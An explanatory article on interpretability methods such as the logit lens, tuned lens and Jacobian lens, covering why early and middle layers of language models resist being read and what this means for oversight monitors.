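# Why the early and middle layers of language models are hard to read, and what that means for oversight

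## What a layer holds and what it means to read it

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. A model computes each prediction through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and every layer produces a long list of numbers for each piece of the text. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Much of the interest in this work comes from safety, because an overseer who could read the numbers would depend less on what the model writes.

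Methods that turn internal states into words have tended to work best near the output. Newer ones also work well in the middle of the network, but the early layers remain difficult. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced one of the most successful of these methods, but its results were still noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

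### From text to a prediction

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. An embedding table then assigns each token a vector of d numbers (4,096 in this model). That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream's value at one layer and one position is a hidden state, or activation.

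A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it, a step that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write as

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state that enters layer l, and F, which differs from layer to layer, is that layer's contribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the standard design, in which F has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. It scores the current position and all earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix to expand it to many more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, and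 multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back down to d dimensions.

After the last layer, the model normalises the final state, rescaling it to a standard size. It then multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

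Applying the update formula repeatedly shows that the final state equals h(l) plus every update from layer l onward. Anyone who wants to read h(l) early therefore has to ignore the later updates or estimate them. (Ignoring them gives the logit lens, the oldest of the methods that decode into vocabulary.)

Two vectors must have the same number of entries to be added, so every hidden state in the stack has d entries. The formula doesn't require a direction to mean the same thing at every layer. Each layer reads the stream through its own learned matrices, and its update can cancel a component along one direction and re-create it along another. "Plural noun" might lie along one direction at layer 5 and a different one at layer 25, and the model would still work as long as the layers after 25 had learned matrices to match. However, the h(l) term carries forward whatever the updates leave unchanged,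 which tends to keep features along the same directions. How much those directions actually change across layers has to be measured.

In theory, individual entries of the vector have no natural meaning either. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out one entry from the others, so a property may lie along any direction. In practice, some entries are special, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes to Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

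Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a percentage of the way from input to output. Layer 16 of 32 is at 50%. Gurnee and colleagues report their results this way, for 25 evenly spaced layers renumbered from 0 to 100.

Some recent models no longer fit the formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes several parallel residual streams instead of one. Each layer takes a weighted mix of the streams as input and distributes its output across them, and a learned matrix recombines the streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. This difficulty may be smaller than it sounds, because *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports near-identity mixing in the 284-billion-parameter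 DeepSeek-V4-Flash, meaning that each stream stays mostly separate from the others.

### Four meanings of "readable"

The statement that a layer can be read may make any of four claims:

- The information is present. Some procedure, however elaborate, could recover it from the hidden state.
- A simple decoder can extract it.
- A readout can put it into words, without anyone having specified beforehand what to look for.
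- The model uses it, so that changing this part of the hidden state changes the output accordingly.

Suppose a model completes the prompt "The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun is" with "red" in two steps, going from the description to Mars and then from Mars to its colour. Consider the hidden state at the last token, "is".

Before the first layer, this state reflects only the word "is" and perhaps its position. Once attention has brought in the earlier words, the state differs from what it would be if the prompt had said "fifth planet". An analyst could reconstruct the prompt from it, look up the planet and find that it is Mars. The state therefore contains enough information to determine the answer, although the model has not yet identified any planet.

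Some layers later, the model has done the lookup itself, and a linear probe can tell Mars prompts from Jupiter prompts. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden states to detect one property chosen in advance. If every Mars prompt contains the word "fourth", the probe may have learned to detect that word instead. Ruling this out requires prompts with other cues, such as "the planet with Olympus Mons".

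A readout that returns words might still fail at this layer. It could return "planet" or noise instead of "Mars", because the direction the probe found may not match anything the readout can express. Even if it returns "Mars", the model might not rely on that information. To find out, an experimenter would replace the Mars component with a Neptune component and see whether the answer changes to "blue". If it stays "red", the model may have produced the colour another way, such as through a memorised link between "fourth planet" and "red".

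Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test on real models. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", their readout showed "spider" at intermediate layers, and swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, swaps made the answer matching the new concept Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer in 70% of trials. In these tests, the model usually used the concept that the readout named, though a 30% failure rate is substantial.

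A model can use what the readout shows for some tasks but not for others. The same researchers gave the model Spanish passages, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. When they swapped the representation of Spanish for that of French, the model named French as the passage's language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must represent the language somehow to do that, so the experiment shows only that continuation does not depend on the part that appears in the readout.

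Line lengths gave the opposite result. A model can evidently use a quantity that a good readout does not show. The model broke lines at about the right width even though no number appeared in the readout, and swapping the number directions did not move the break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

Negative results from such interventions are weaker evidence than positive ones. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may use a piece of information even if removing it does not change the model's behaviour, because a redundant copy elsewhere in the network may take over.

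### Usable information

The claim that "a simple decoder can extract it" can be stated exactly. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is high between the messages and the opponent's plans, because an analyst with unlimited computing power could decrypt the messages. Anyone else would learn almost nothing from them.

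Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of permitted decoders. Let Y be the property of interest, here the planet. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise (negative log-probability of the right answer) that a decoder in V can reach without seeing the hidden state h, and H_V(Y | h) is the lowest it can reach after seeing it. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

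Suppose there are eight equally likely planets and V is the set of linear classifiers. A blind guess leaves 3 bits of surprise. If the best linear classifier at layer 10 does no better than guessing, the usable information there is zero. If the best one at layer 20 always gives the right planet a probability of 0.9, the remaining surprise is about 0.15 bits and the usable information is about 2.85 bits. If V includes every possible function, the measure becomes Shannon's, and it is 3 bits at both layers provided that the states still determine the prompt.

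This matters when comparing layers. Shannon information obeys the data processing inequality, which states that no computation on a variable can increase what it reveals about something else. Each layer's states, taken across all token positions, are a function of the previous layer's states, so the Shannon information about the planet can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next. Usable information can rise because, as Xu and colleagues note, computation can create it, as decryption does. A model does something comparable when it turns "fourth planet from the Sun" into a form from which a linear classifier can identify Mars.

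The result then depends on the choice of V. If the set is too narrow, its decoders can miss most of the information in a highly nonlinear encoding, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes. A decoder from too wide a set may compute the answer itself. For example, a large network attached to layer 2 could learn some astronomy and compute Mars from the words of the prompt. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest decoder that will do, along with a control run on randomly assigned labels. If a decoder scores about as well on random labels as on the real ones, its success is weak evidence about the hidden state.

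### Why presence is a weak standard

Early and middle layers mostly preserve the information in the input text, so its loss is not the main reason they are hard to read. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token.

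The proof treats the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, which a random draw has probability zero of hitting. It is not zero everywhere, because some parameters give the two prompts different states. Random initialisation therefore avoids collisions with probability one, and gradient descent does not reintroduce them, because it never maps a region of positive volume to one of zero volume. In a test on trained models that compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs per layer, no two were identical.

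They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text. It needs the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. It runs the model on candidates for the first token, keeps the one whose state matches, and moves on to the next. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average.

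Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing. This is true of the input and whatever follows from it, but the claim is weaker than it seems because the theorem also applies to a network with random weights. That network's hidden states determine the phrase "fourth planet from the Sun" just as fully as a trained model's do, so by this standard Mars is present even in an untrained network. SIPIT recovers the prompt, which an overseer usually has anyway, but it does not show whether the model has worked out that the answer is Mars.

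The guarantee is also limited to idealised models with real-valued parameters, as von Strauss (2025) stresses in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, which extends the theorem layer by layer. He found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number, mostly in deeper layers, when he rounded them to 4 bits. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves that finite precision limits how many inputs any transformer can tell apart. A single hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. This limit seldom matters because most of those prompts are gibberish.

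In practice, much less of the text can be recovered. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several language models and trained a decoder to reconstruct the input from one vector, the last layer's hidden state at the last token. On small Llama and Qwen models, the decoders got about 35% of the tokens right for 16-token texts, but only 5% to 6% for 512-token texts, barely more than the 4.7% Badger measured on small untrained networks. A stronger decoder might do better, but the same procedure recovered far more from networks trained to reproduce their input, so the decoder's limits probably don't fully explain the poor recovery. These results are consistent with the theorem, because two states can differ, as it requires, even if no practical decoder can identify which text each came from.

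### Three explanations for a failed readout

When a readout returns noise at some depth, the reading method may be at fault, the information may be encoded in a form that is hard to read, or there may be nothing to read yet. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

If a reader fails because it was built for another layer's coordinates or has no word for the content, then an equally simple reader fitted to the layer being read, or one with a better vocabulary, should succeed. If many properties overlap in one vector, or a property is stored nonlinearly, refitting will help little. Reading the content will then take a more powerful decoder or one that can separate the overlapping parts, and interventions should still show that the model relies on the content. If the model has not yet formed the content, only a decoder that does the missing computation itself will find it, and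 the layer will have no Mars component to swap for Neptune.

The reason a layer is hard to read may well differ between 10% and 50% of depth, and between kinds of content, such as a planet's name and an intention to deceive. What an overseer should do depends on that reason. If the reader is bad, the overseer needs a better one. If the encoding is tangled, the overseer may need a different kind of tool. If the content has not formed yet, a monitor (a system that watches a model's text or hidden states and flags behaviour for review) loses nothing, provided that the content becomes readable at some later layer before the model acts on it.

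## The logit lens and its decline away from the output

The logit lens is the simplest way to turn a hidden state into words. It applies the model's own last step, the unembedding, to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, skipping the layers after it. It needs no training, and researchers still use it as the baseline for newer methods.

### Deriving the lens

Let U(l) be the sum of the updates that the model adds to h(l) on the way to the final state, and let W be the unembedding matrix. The model's scores for the next token are then

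scores = W · norm(h(l) + U(l))

where norm is the final normalisation. Belrose and colleagues obtain the logit lens by setting U(l) to zero:

lens(h(l)) = W · norm(h(l))

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, as it does at the output. Each row of W belongs to one token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised state. The lens therefore returns the tokens whose rows line up best with the state. Normalisation includes dividing the state by its size, which doesn't change which token comes first but does change how confident the prediction looks.

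If we use the logit lens to forecast the output, we assume that the later updates would leave the ranking of tokens roughly unchanged. If we use it to describe what the layer holds now, we instead assume that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) puts it, and that the vocabulary has a token for the concept.

A toy model with a two-number hidden state shows the difference between a wrong forecast and a wrong description. Let the direction for "Mars" be (1, 0) and the direction for "red" be (0, 1). At layer 20 the state is (3, 0), and later updates add (−3, 3), so the final state is (0, 3) and the model outputs "red". The lens at layer 20 returns "Mars", which is a wrong forecast but a correct description. Now suppose the model stores Mars along (0, 1) at layer 10, and the following layers read it from that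 direction. The lens at layer 10 returns "red", which is a wrong description, and nothing in the readout reveals the mistake. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions and perhaps 100,000 tokens, a concept stored along a different direction from the one the lens uses is more likely to be read as an unrelated word or word fragment.

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), the blog post that introduced the logit lens, points out that the lens would return nonsense if every layer rotated its input before doing anything else, even though the network could still carry out the same computation. Additive updates make such rotations less likely. The post adds that training usually penalises large weights, which also discourages rotations by favouring many small changes over a few big ones.

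### GPT-2 in 2020

nostalgebraist tried the lens mainly on the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Then came shallow guesses, often with the right part of speech or register. By the middle of the network the lens usually had a fairly good guess at the next token, and the later layers refined it. Some of these phases were missing for some tokens.

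The test text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens showed "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma instead of the correct "billion". These wrong but sensible guesses suggested that GPT-2 builds a prediction early and then improves it.

Other examples fit this picture less well. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the lens's ranking only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the first "plasma" to copy it, and the word did keep an unusually high rank through the layers at the position where it first occurred. If the lens doesn't show a word at one position, that is therefore only weak evidence that the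 model lacks the information, because attention may copy it from another position in a later layer.

The post first reported that the input disappears from the readout almost immediately after the first layer. After readers objected to the measure, nostalgebraist also compared the readout with the input itself and found a smaller jump. Input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. Nostalgebraist also warned that the hidden states probably contain other information that token scores cannot show.

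### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The lens did much worse on other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar in design to GPT-2. One attempted fix, which kept the model's last layer and skipped only the layers between it and the one being read, helped only partly. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the 32 layers in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

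They also measured how far the lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged the probability that the lens gives it over many positions, and did the same for the model's real output. An unbiased lens would produce the same averages as the model, even if it were often wrong about individual positions. They then compared the two sets of averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

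In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was around 4 to 5 bits. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives the tokens the model actually favours about 16 times too little probability, averaged on a logarithmic scale. At 5 bits the factor is 32. For comparison, the same measure between the outputs of a small Pythia model (160 million parameters) and a large one (12 billion) was 0.0068 bits. A word that appears at the top of a biased readout may therefore be there for almost any text, so an analyst should check how often the lens returns it on unrelated prompts. (The next section takes up the causes of the bias, along with the tuned lens, which corrects for them.)

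The logit lens failed in a different way on BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top reading was often the input token, the word the model had just read. These readouts look orderly and correctly identify the input, but they give an overseer no information beyond the prompt. They also make words in a readout harder to interpret, since a word may be a copy of the input, a guess at the next token or a concept the model is using in an intermediate step.

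### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026

The most detailed recent comparison is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and the newer Jacobian lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required a chain of steps like the planet example in the previous section. In the upper layers, the logit lens returned the intermediate answer, "Mars", and then the final one, "red". Below about 58% of the model's depth, it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The Jacobian lens still returned "color" in some of those layers, so at least part of the noise came from the logit lens itself.

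The gap between the two lenses varied with the task. In a mental arithmetic prompt, the logit lens showed the intermediate value nine and the answer seven, but missed the words "arithmetic" and "math" that the Jacobian lens showed in lower layers. For a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, the logit lens returned mostly noise until the last few layers, while the Jacobian lens showed a coherent series of concepts.

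Over a broader sample of text, Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens starts showing useful intermediate concepts around 62% of the way through the model. Between roughly 38% and 58%, it mostly misses them, and in the first third of the model, none of the three lenses gives meaningful readings. They still call the logit lens very useful in practice, because in the layers where it works, it recovers much of the same content as the Jacobian lens.

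### Differences between model families

The depth at which the lens starts working in one model may not apply to another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, used the lens on ten models from seven families. They tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the models they highlight, both probabilities stayed near zero and then rose sharply at the same layer. The position and shape of this rise differed between models. In OLMo 7B, the rise came in a late layer, and this pattern was already present early in training, after 100 billion tokens.

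These differences in layer profile between model families can affect whether a method works. DoLa, for example, tries to make a model more truthful by contrasting its final probabilities with those the logit lens reads from an earlier layer. It relies on correct answers gaining probability gradually with depth. On a TruthfulQA score that measures the share of probability on correct answers, DoLa raised the first Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.52. It left Llama 3 8B at 0.49 and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46, even after a search for the best settings.

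The strangest case was Google's Gemma 2 9B, where the lens gave the top token a probability of nearly 1.0 in early layers. Evidently, a reading can be unsound even when the lens assigns it high confidence. Some of that confidence could also be an artefact, since Da Silva and colleagues write their formula without the normalisation step, which controls how sharp the probabilities are. They checked whether architectural features, such as the number of layers or the vocabulary size, might explain the differences between models, and found no pattern. They note that Google trained Gemma 2 9B to imitate a larger model, but they could not test whether this was the reason.

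Profiles are more alike within a model family. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) treated the first l layers of a model plus the logit lens as a small language model. They did this for every layer of 50 models and compared the resulting predictions on 10,000 texts. Models of the same type followed similar paths from the first layer to the last, which suggests that the differences between families are systematic.

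The large steps along those paths are harder to reconcile with a prediction that improves smoothly. The median divergence between neighbouring layers was 3.0 bits per byte of text, with a very wide spread, compared with 2.2 between two models picked at random and 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version. Yet the hidden states change little between layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that neighbouring states in Llama 3.1 70B point in very similar directions, though much of that similarity comes from a component that all the states share. The lens seems to turn modest changes in the state into large changes in the readout. Kishino and colleagues themselves warn that its output from shallow layers contains substantial noise.

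Architecture can also make a large difference. *Looped* models run the same group of layers several times. In one example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model described a ball game without using the word "ball". Halfway up the stack, the logit lens found only punctuation fragments, at probabilities of about 0.001, while the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. In the looped model Huginn-0125, the logit lens found the right word at every depth, although weakly. Poor readings in the early and middle layers are common, but not an inevitable result of depth.

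### Why agreement with the output is a misleading score

Many studies judge a lens by comparing its reading with the model's final prediction, for example by measuring the KL divergence between the two or counting how often their top tokens match. Csordás and colleagues did both for Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The readings stayed far from the output until around the middle of the network, then began to converge on it. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens and report that about 60% to 80% of the top tokens in early layers differ from the final ones.

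Such curves must rise towards the output, even if a perfect reader could decode every layer. After the last layer there are no updates left to ignore, so U is zero, the lens is identical to the model's own final step, and agreement is perfect. Any earlier layer whose reading differs from the output must score worse. The curve need not rise at every step, and the depth at which it turns upward can be informative.

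In the toy model above, the lens at layer 20 correctly returned "Mars", but that reading counts as a failure when scored against the final answer, "red". A method that ignored Mars and guessed that the answer would be a colour would score better. Low agreement at an early layer could therefore mean that the lens misread the state, or that it correctly read a state from before the model had computed the answer. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the current prediction. Their evidence includes a test that doesn't use the lens, in which skipping a layer in that half had little effect on how the model processed later tokens.

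The ranking of lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on how they are scored. Gurnee and colleagues used six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the output, and checked whether each lens listed that concept among its top tokens. The Jacobian lens came first, the logit lens second and the tuned lens last. They also used KL divergence to measure how closely each lens's readings matched the model's output. On this score the tuned lens, which is trained to match the output, came first at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens through most of the network.

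Scoring a lens against known content avoids rewarding it for guessing ahead. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) used such a score for transliteration, which means rewriting a word in another script. When Llama-3.1-8B converted Malayalam words into scripts such as Arabic or Devanagari, the logit lens found pieces of the word in Latin letters, which neither the source word nor the target script used. The test covered only the last ten layers, where such readings had looked coherent in earlier examples, so it doesn't show whether the lens works in the first two-thirds of the model. The researchers also point out that newer tokenizers cut Devanagari characters into pieces smaller than a letter. Some fragments in a readout may simply reflect how the tokenizer splits words.

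*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found this decline in models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a particular trait. It measured how much probability the logit lens gave to words related to that trait. In a 16-layer OLMo model, the score at layer 7 was at or below the noise level in nearly every condition, and readings from later layers were more often substantially better. A language decoder, which describes hidden states in free text, performed well at both layer 7 and layer 14. Information about the trait was therefore present at layer 7, about 44% of the way through the model, in a form that the logit lens could not read.

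Without a second lens for comparison, even scoring the logit lens against known content can't show whether a concept is unreadable or the model hasn't formed it yet. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens provides that comparison between about 38% and 58% of the network's depth. In the first third of the network, both lenses return noise, so comparing them can't settle which explanation is right.

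## Shifted and rotated coordinates

A lens can fail on a layer that holds the right concept if the layer stores it in different coordinates from those the unembedding uses. The coordinates differ because the model gradually changes how it encodes the same information from layer to layer, a process Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. Drift causes an error, called basis mismatch, only when a readout built for one layer's coordinates is applied to another's. A probe trained and used at layer 10 avoids this error, however much the encoding there differs from the one at the output.

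Coordinates can differ between layers in several ways. Every state at a layer may carry the same offset, which later layers remove. A few entries of the state vector may be large enough to dominate the rest. The features may also rotate, stretch or shrink. An affine map, which multiplies the state by a matrix and then adds a constant vector, can correct for all of these. If coordinates are the main problem, fitting a separate map for each layer should make those layers readable.

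### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and the output's direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and for "dog" is (0, 1), so the first entry is the score for cat and the second is the score for dog. Suppose also that a middle layer represents cat as (0, 1) and dog as (−1, 0), which are the output's directions rotated by a quarter turn.

The logit lens gives the cat state a score of 0 for cat and 1 for dog, so it misreads the state as dog. It gives the dog state −1 for cat and 0 for dog, so it reads that state as dog too. The second reading is right only by luck, but an analyst who tried the lens on dog prompts alone would think it worked. The map (x, y) → (y, −x) makes both readings correct, because it sends the cat state (0, 1) to (1, 0) and the dog state (−1, 0) to (0, 1).

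If the layer instead adds an offset of (0, 3) to every state, with no rotation, cat becomes (1, 3) and dog becomes (0, 4), so the lens reads both as dog. Subtracting (0, 3) from each state before applying the lens restores the correct readings.

With both the shift and the rotation, cat is (0, 4) and dog is (−1, 3). Undoing the rotation gives (4, 0) and (3, 1), and every state reads as cat. The reader must also subtract the offset, which is now (3, 0), to recover (1, 0) and (0, 1). A partial correction can therefore replace one wrong answer with another.

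Suppose the state also has a third entry, an outlier that is 100 at this layer and that a later layer cancels. If the unembedding's row for dog has a weight of 0.05 on that entry and the row for cat has a weight of 0, the state (1, 0, 100) scores 1 for cat and 5 for dog. The lens reports dog because it applies the unembedding before the later layer cancels the outlier.

### Offsets and outliers in real models

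Offsets in real models are large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the hidden states of each token type, then averaged those averages to find the overall centre. The distance from this centre to the origin grew across the layers from 35 to 379 in GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 in Gemma 2. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, a typical token type's distance from the centre was only about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin.

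An offset misleads the lens only if it differs from the offset at the output, which the unembedding is adapted to. In GPT-2 the offsets must differ, because the average combined update between the first and last measurements is at least 344 units long (379 minus 35). The lens replaces these updates with zero, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice, as Belrose and colleagues point out.

The most extreme outliers are *massive activations*, entries that can exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise and disappear. The paper counts attention and MLP blocks separately, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. Block 4 writes the huge values into the residual stream. Later blocks change those entries by amounts typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the values persist until block 62 writes nearly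 the same values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the outliers last from block 14 of 72 until blocks 70 and 72. A lens applied between the blocks that write the outliers and those that cancel them leaves out the cancellation.

However, massive activations affect few tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found them mainly on the first token of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They may explain an odd reading at a punctuation mark, but not why the lens returns fragments at most other positions.

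Another kind of outlier is active on most inputs. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found 36 such entries, out of 5,120, in the last layer of Pythia-12B. When they set every other entry to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens across 50,000 test passages, compared with 7,504 normally, and its favourite was "the". When they instead removed the 36 entries, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%. The rows of the unembedding for common words tend to have high values at these entries, so the entries act as a built-in preference for common words. (OPT-13B and Gemma 9B barely depended on theirs.)

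Most of these last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers. A lens applied to an earlier layer may therefore leave out much of the preference for common words and rank rare fragments too high. This could explain part of the 4 to 5 bits of bias in GPT-Neo, although Macocco and colleagues did not test the logit lens.

### How far features turn

Outliers also distort measurements of rotation. Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), which introduced the term "rogue dimensions", showed that a few entries dominate the cosine similarity between any two tokens. Whether two layers look alike can therefore depend mainly on whether they share an outlier.

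Belrose and colleagues found this problem in Pythia 12B. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how strongly each pair of entries varies together, and compared these matrices across layers. Two outlier entries that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. Once they removed these, the similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. In many models, the last layer's covariance also differed sharply from that of the layers before it, which is a problem for a lens that treats every layer as if it were the last.

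Each layer turns the hidden state. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle between the hidden states of neighbouring layers in Pythia models. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the state by almost 90 degrees, and most middle layers turned it by about 26 degrees. If each 26-degree turn were in a direction unrelated to the earlier ones, the cosine similarity with the starting state would be about 0.35 after ten layers and 0.12 after twenty.

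Drift and new content can both change the covariance and the angle of the state, so neither measure is enough to tell them apart. When a layer computes that the fourth planet is Mars and adds a Mars component, the state turns and the covariance changes, even if every existing feature stays where it was. To show drift, researchers have to track the same property through several layers.

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked the directions of 17 concepts across the layers of 29 models. Henry computed a concept's direction at each layer by taking the average state for sentences that express the concept and subtracting the average for matched sentences that don't. Across the range of layers in which a concept takes shape, the first and last directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation noise alone would have given a similarity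 of about 0.97. The direction usually turns more slowly later on, but Henry did not measure whether the direction it settles into matches the one at the output.

These numbers come from one independent researcher, who withdrew several claims in the second version of the paper. The method also has a weakness that more data would not fix. If the two sets of sentences differ in wording as well as meaning, the early direction may reflect wording and the later one meaning. The cosine between them would then fall because they capture different properties, even if the encoding of each property had not changed between layers.

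*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a less gradual pattern for a model's preferences between options. Probes trained at layers 2 to 17 were nearly perpendicular to those trained at layers 29 to 59. Within the later group, the directions agreed well (at least 0.5, and at least 0.8 for neighbouring layers). Probes also predicted poorly when moved from one half of the network to the other. The coordinates here seem to change mainly between two fairly stable stretches of layers.

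An affine map can undo a rotation for many concepts at once only if the concepts rotate together, as cat and dog do in the toy example, where a single quarter turn corrects both. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) suggests that related concepts do rotate together. It examined several directions that make a model more or less inclined to take risks. Over many layers, most of them became nearly perpendicular to their earlier orientations, yet the angles between them within each layer stayed much the same. One direction, built from a risk-taking persona, rotated much less and still had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 with itself 14 to 16 layers away.

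### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to correct for offset and rotation together. It inserts an affine map, which they call a translator, before the model's own final step:

tuned lens(h(l)) = W · norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

Each layer l has its own d × d matrix A(l) and its own bias term b(l), a vector of d numbers. If A(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and b(l) is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens. In the toy example with both rotation and offset, A would be the quarter turn and b would be (−3, 0).

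The tuned lens turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts only A and b, leaving the language model frozen, to lower the KL divergence between these probabilities and the full model's. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. They started each map at the identity and used a penalty to keep it close to the identity, which matters for interpreting the results below.

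The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the correct answer, so training does not reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. The lens also reuses the model's unembedding instead of learning a new one for each layer. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, each layer's translator has about 17 million parameters, while a new unembedding would have over 500 million.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the models tested. (Perplexity is lower when a predictor gives the actual text a higher probability.) It was also much less biased towards particular tokens. The tuned lens gave plausible predictions on the GPT-Neo-2.7B example in which the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21.

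Belrose and colleagues also measured basis mismatch directly, by applying the translator trained for one layer to the states of another. They called the resulting increase in prediction error the *transfer penalty*. In Pythia 12B, the penalty was small between nearby layers. It tended to be larger between layers whose covariance matrices were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity. Translators trained on layers with the two outlier entries did worse on layers without them than the other way round. These results fit the drift explanation well, since a translator's errors grow as the coordinates move away from those it was trained on.

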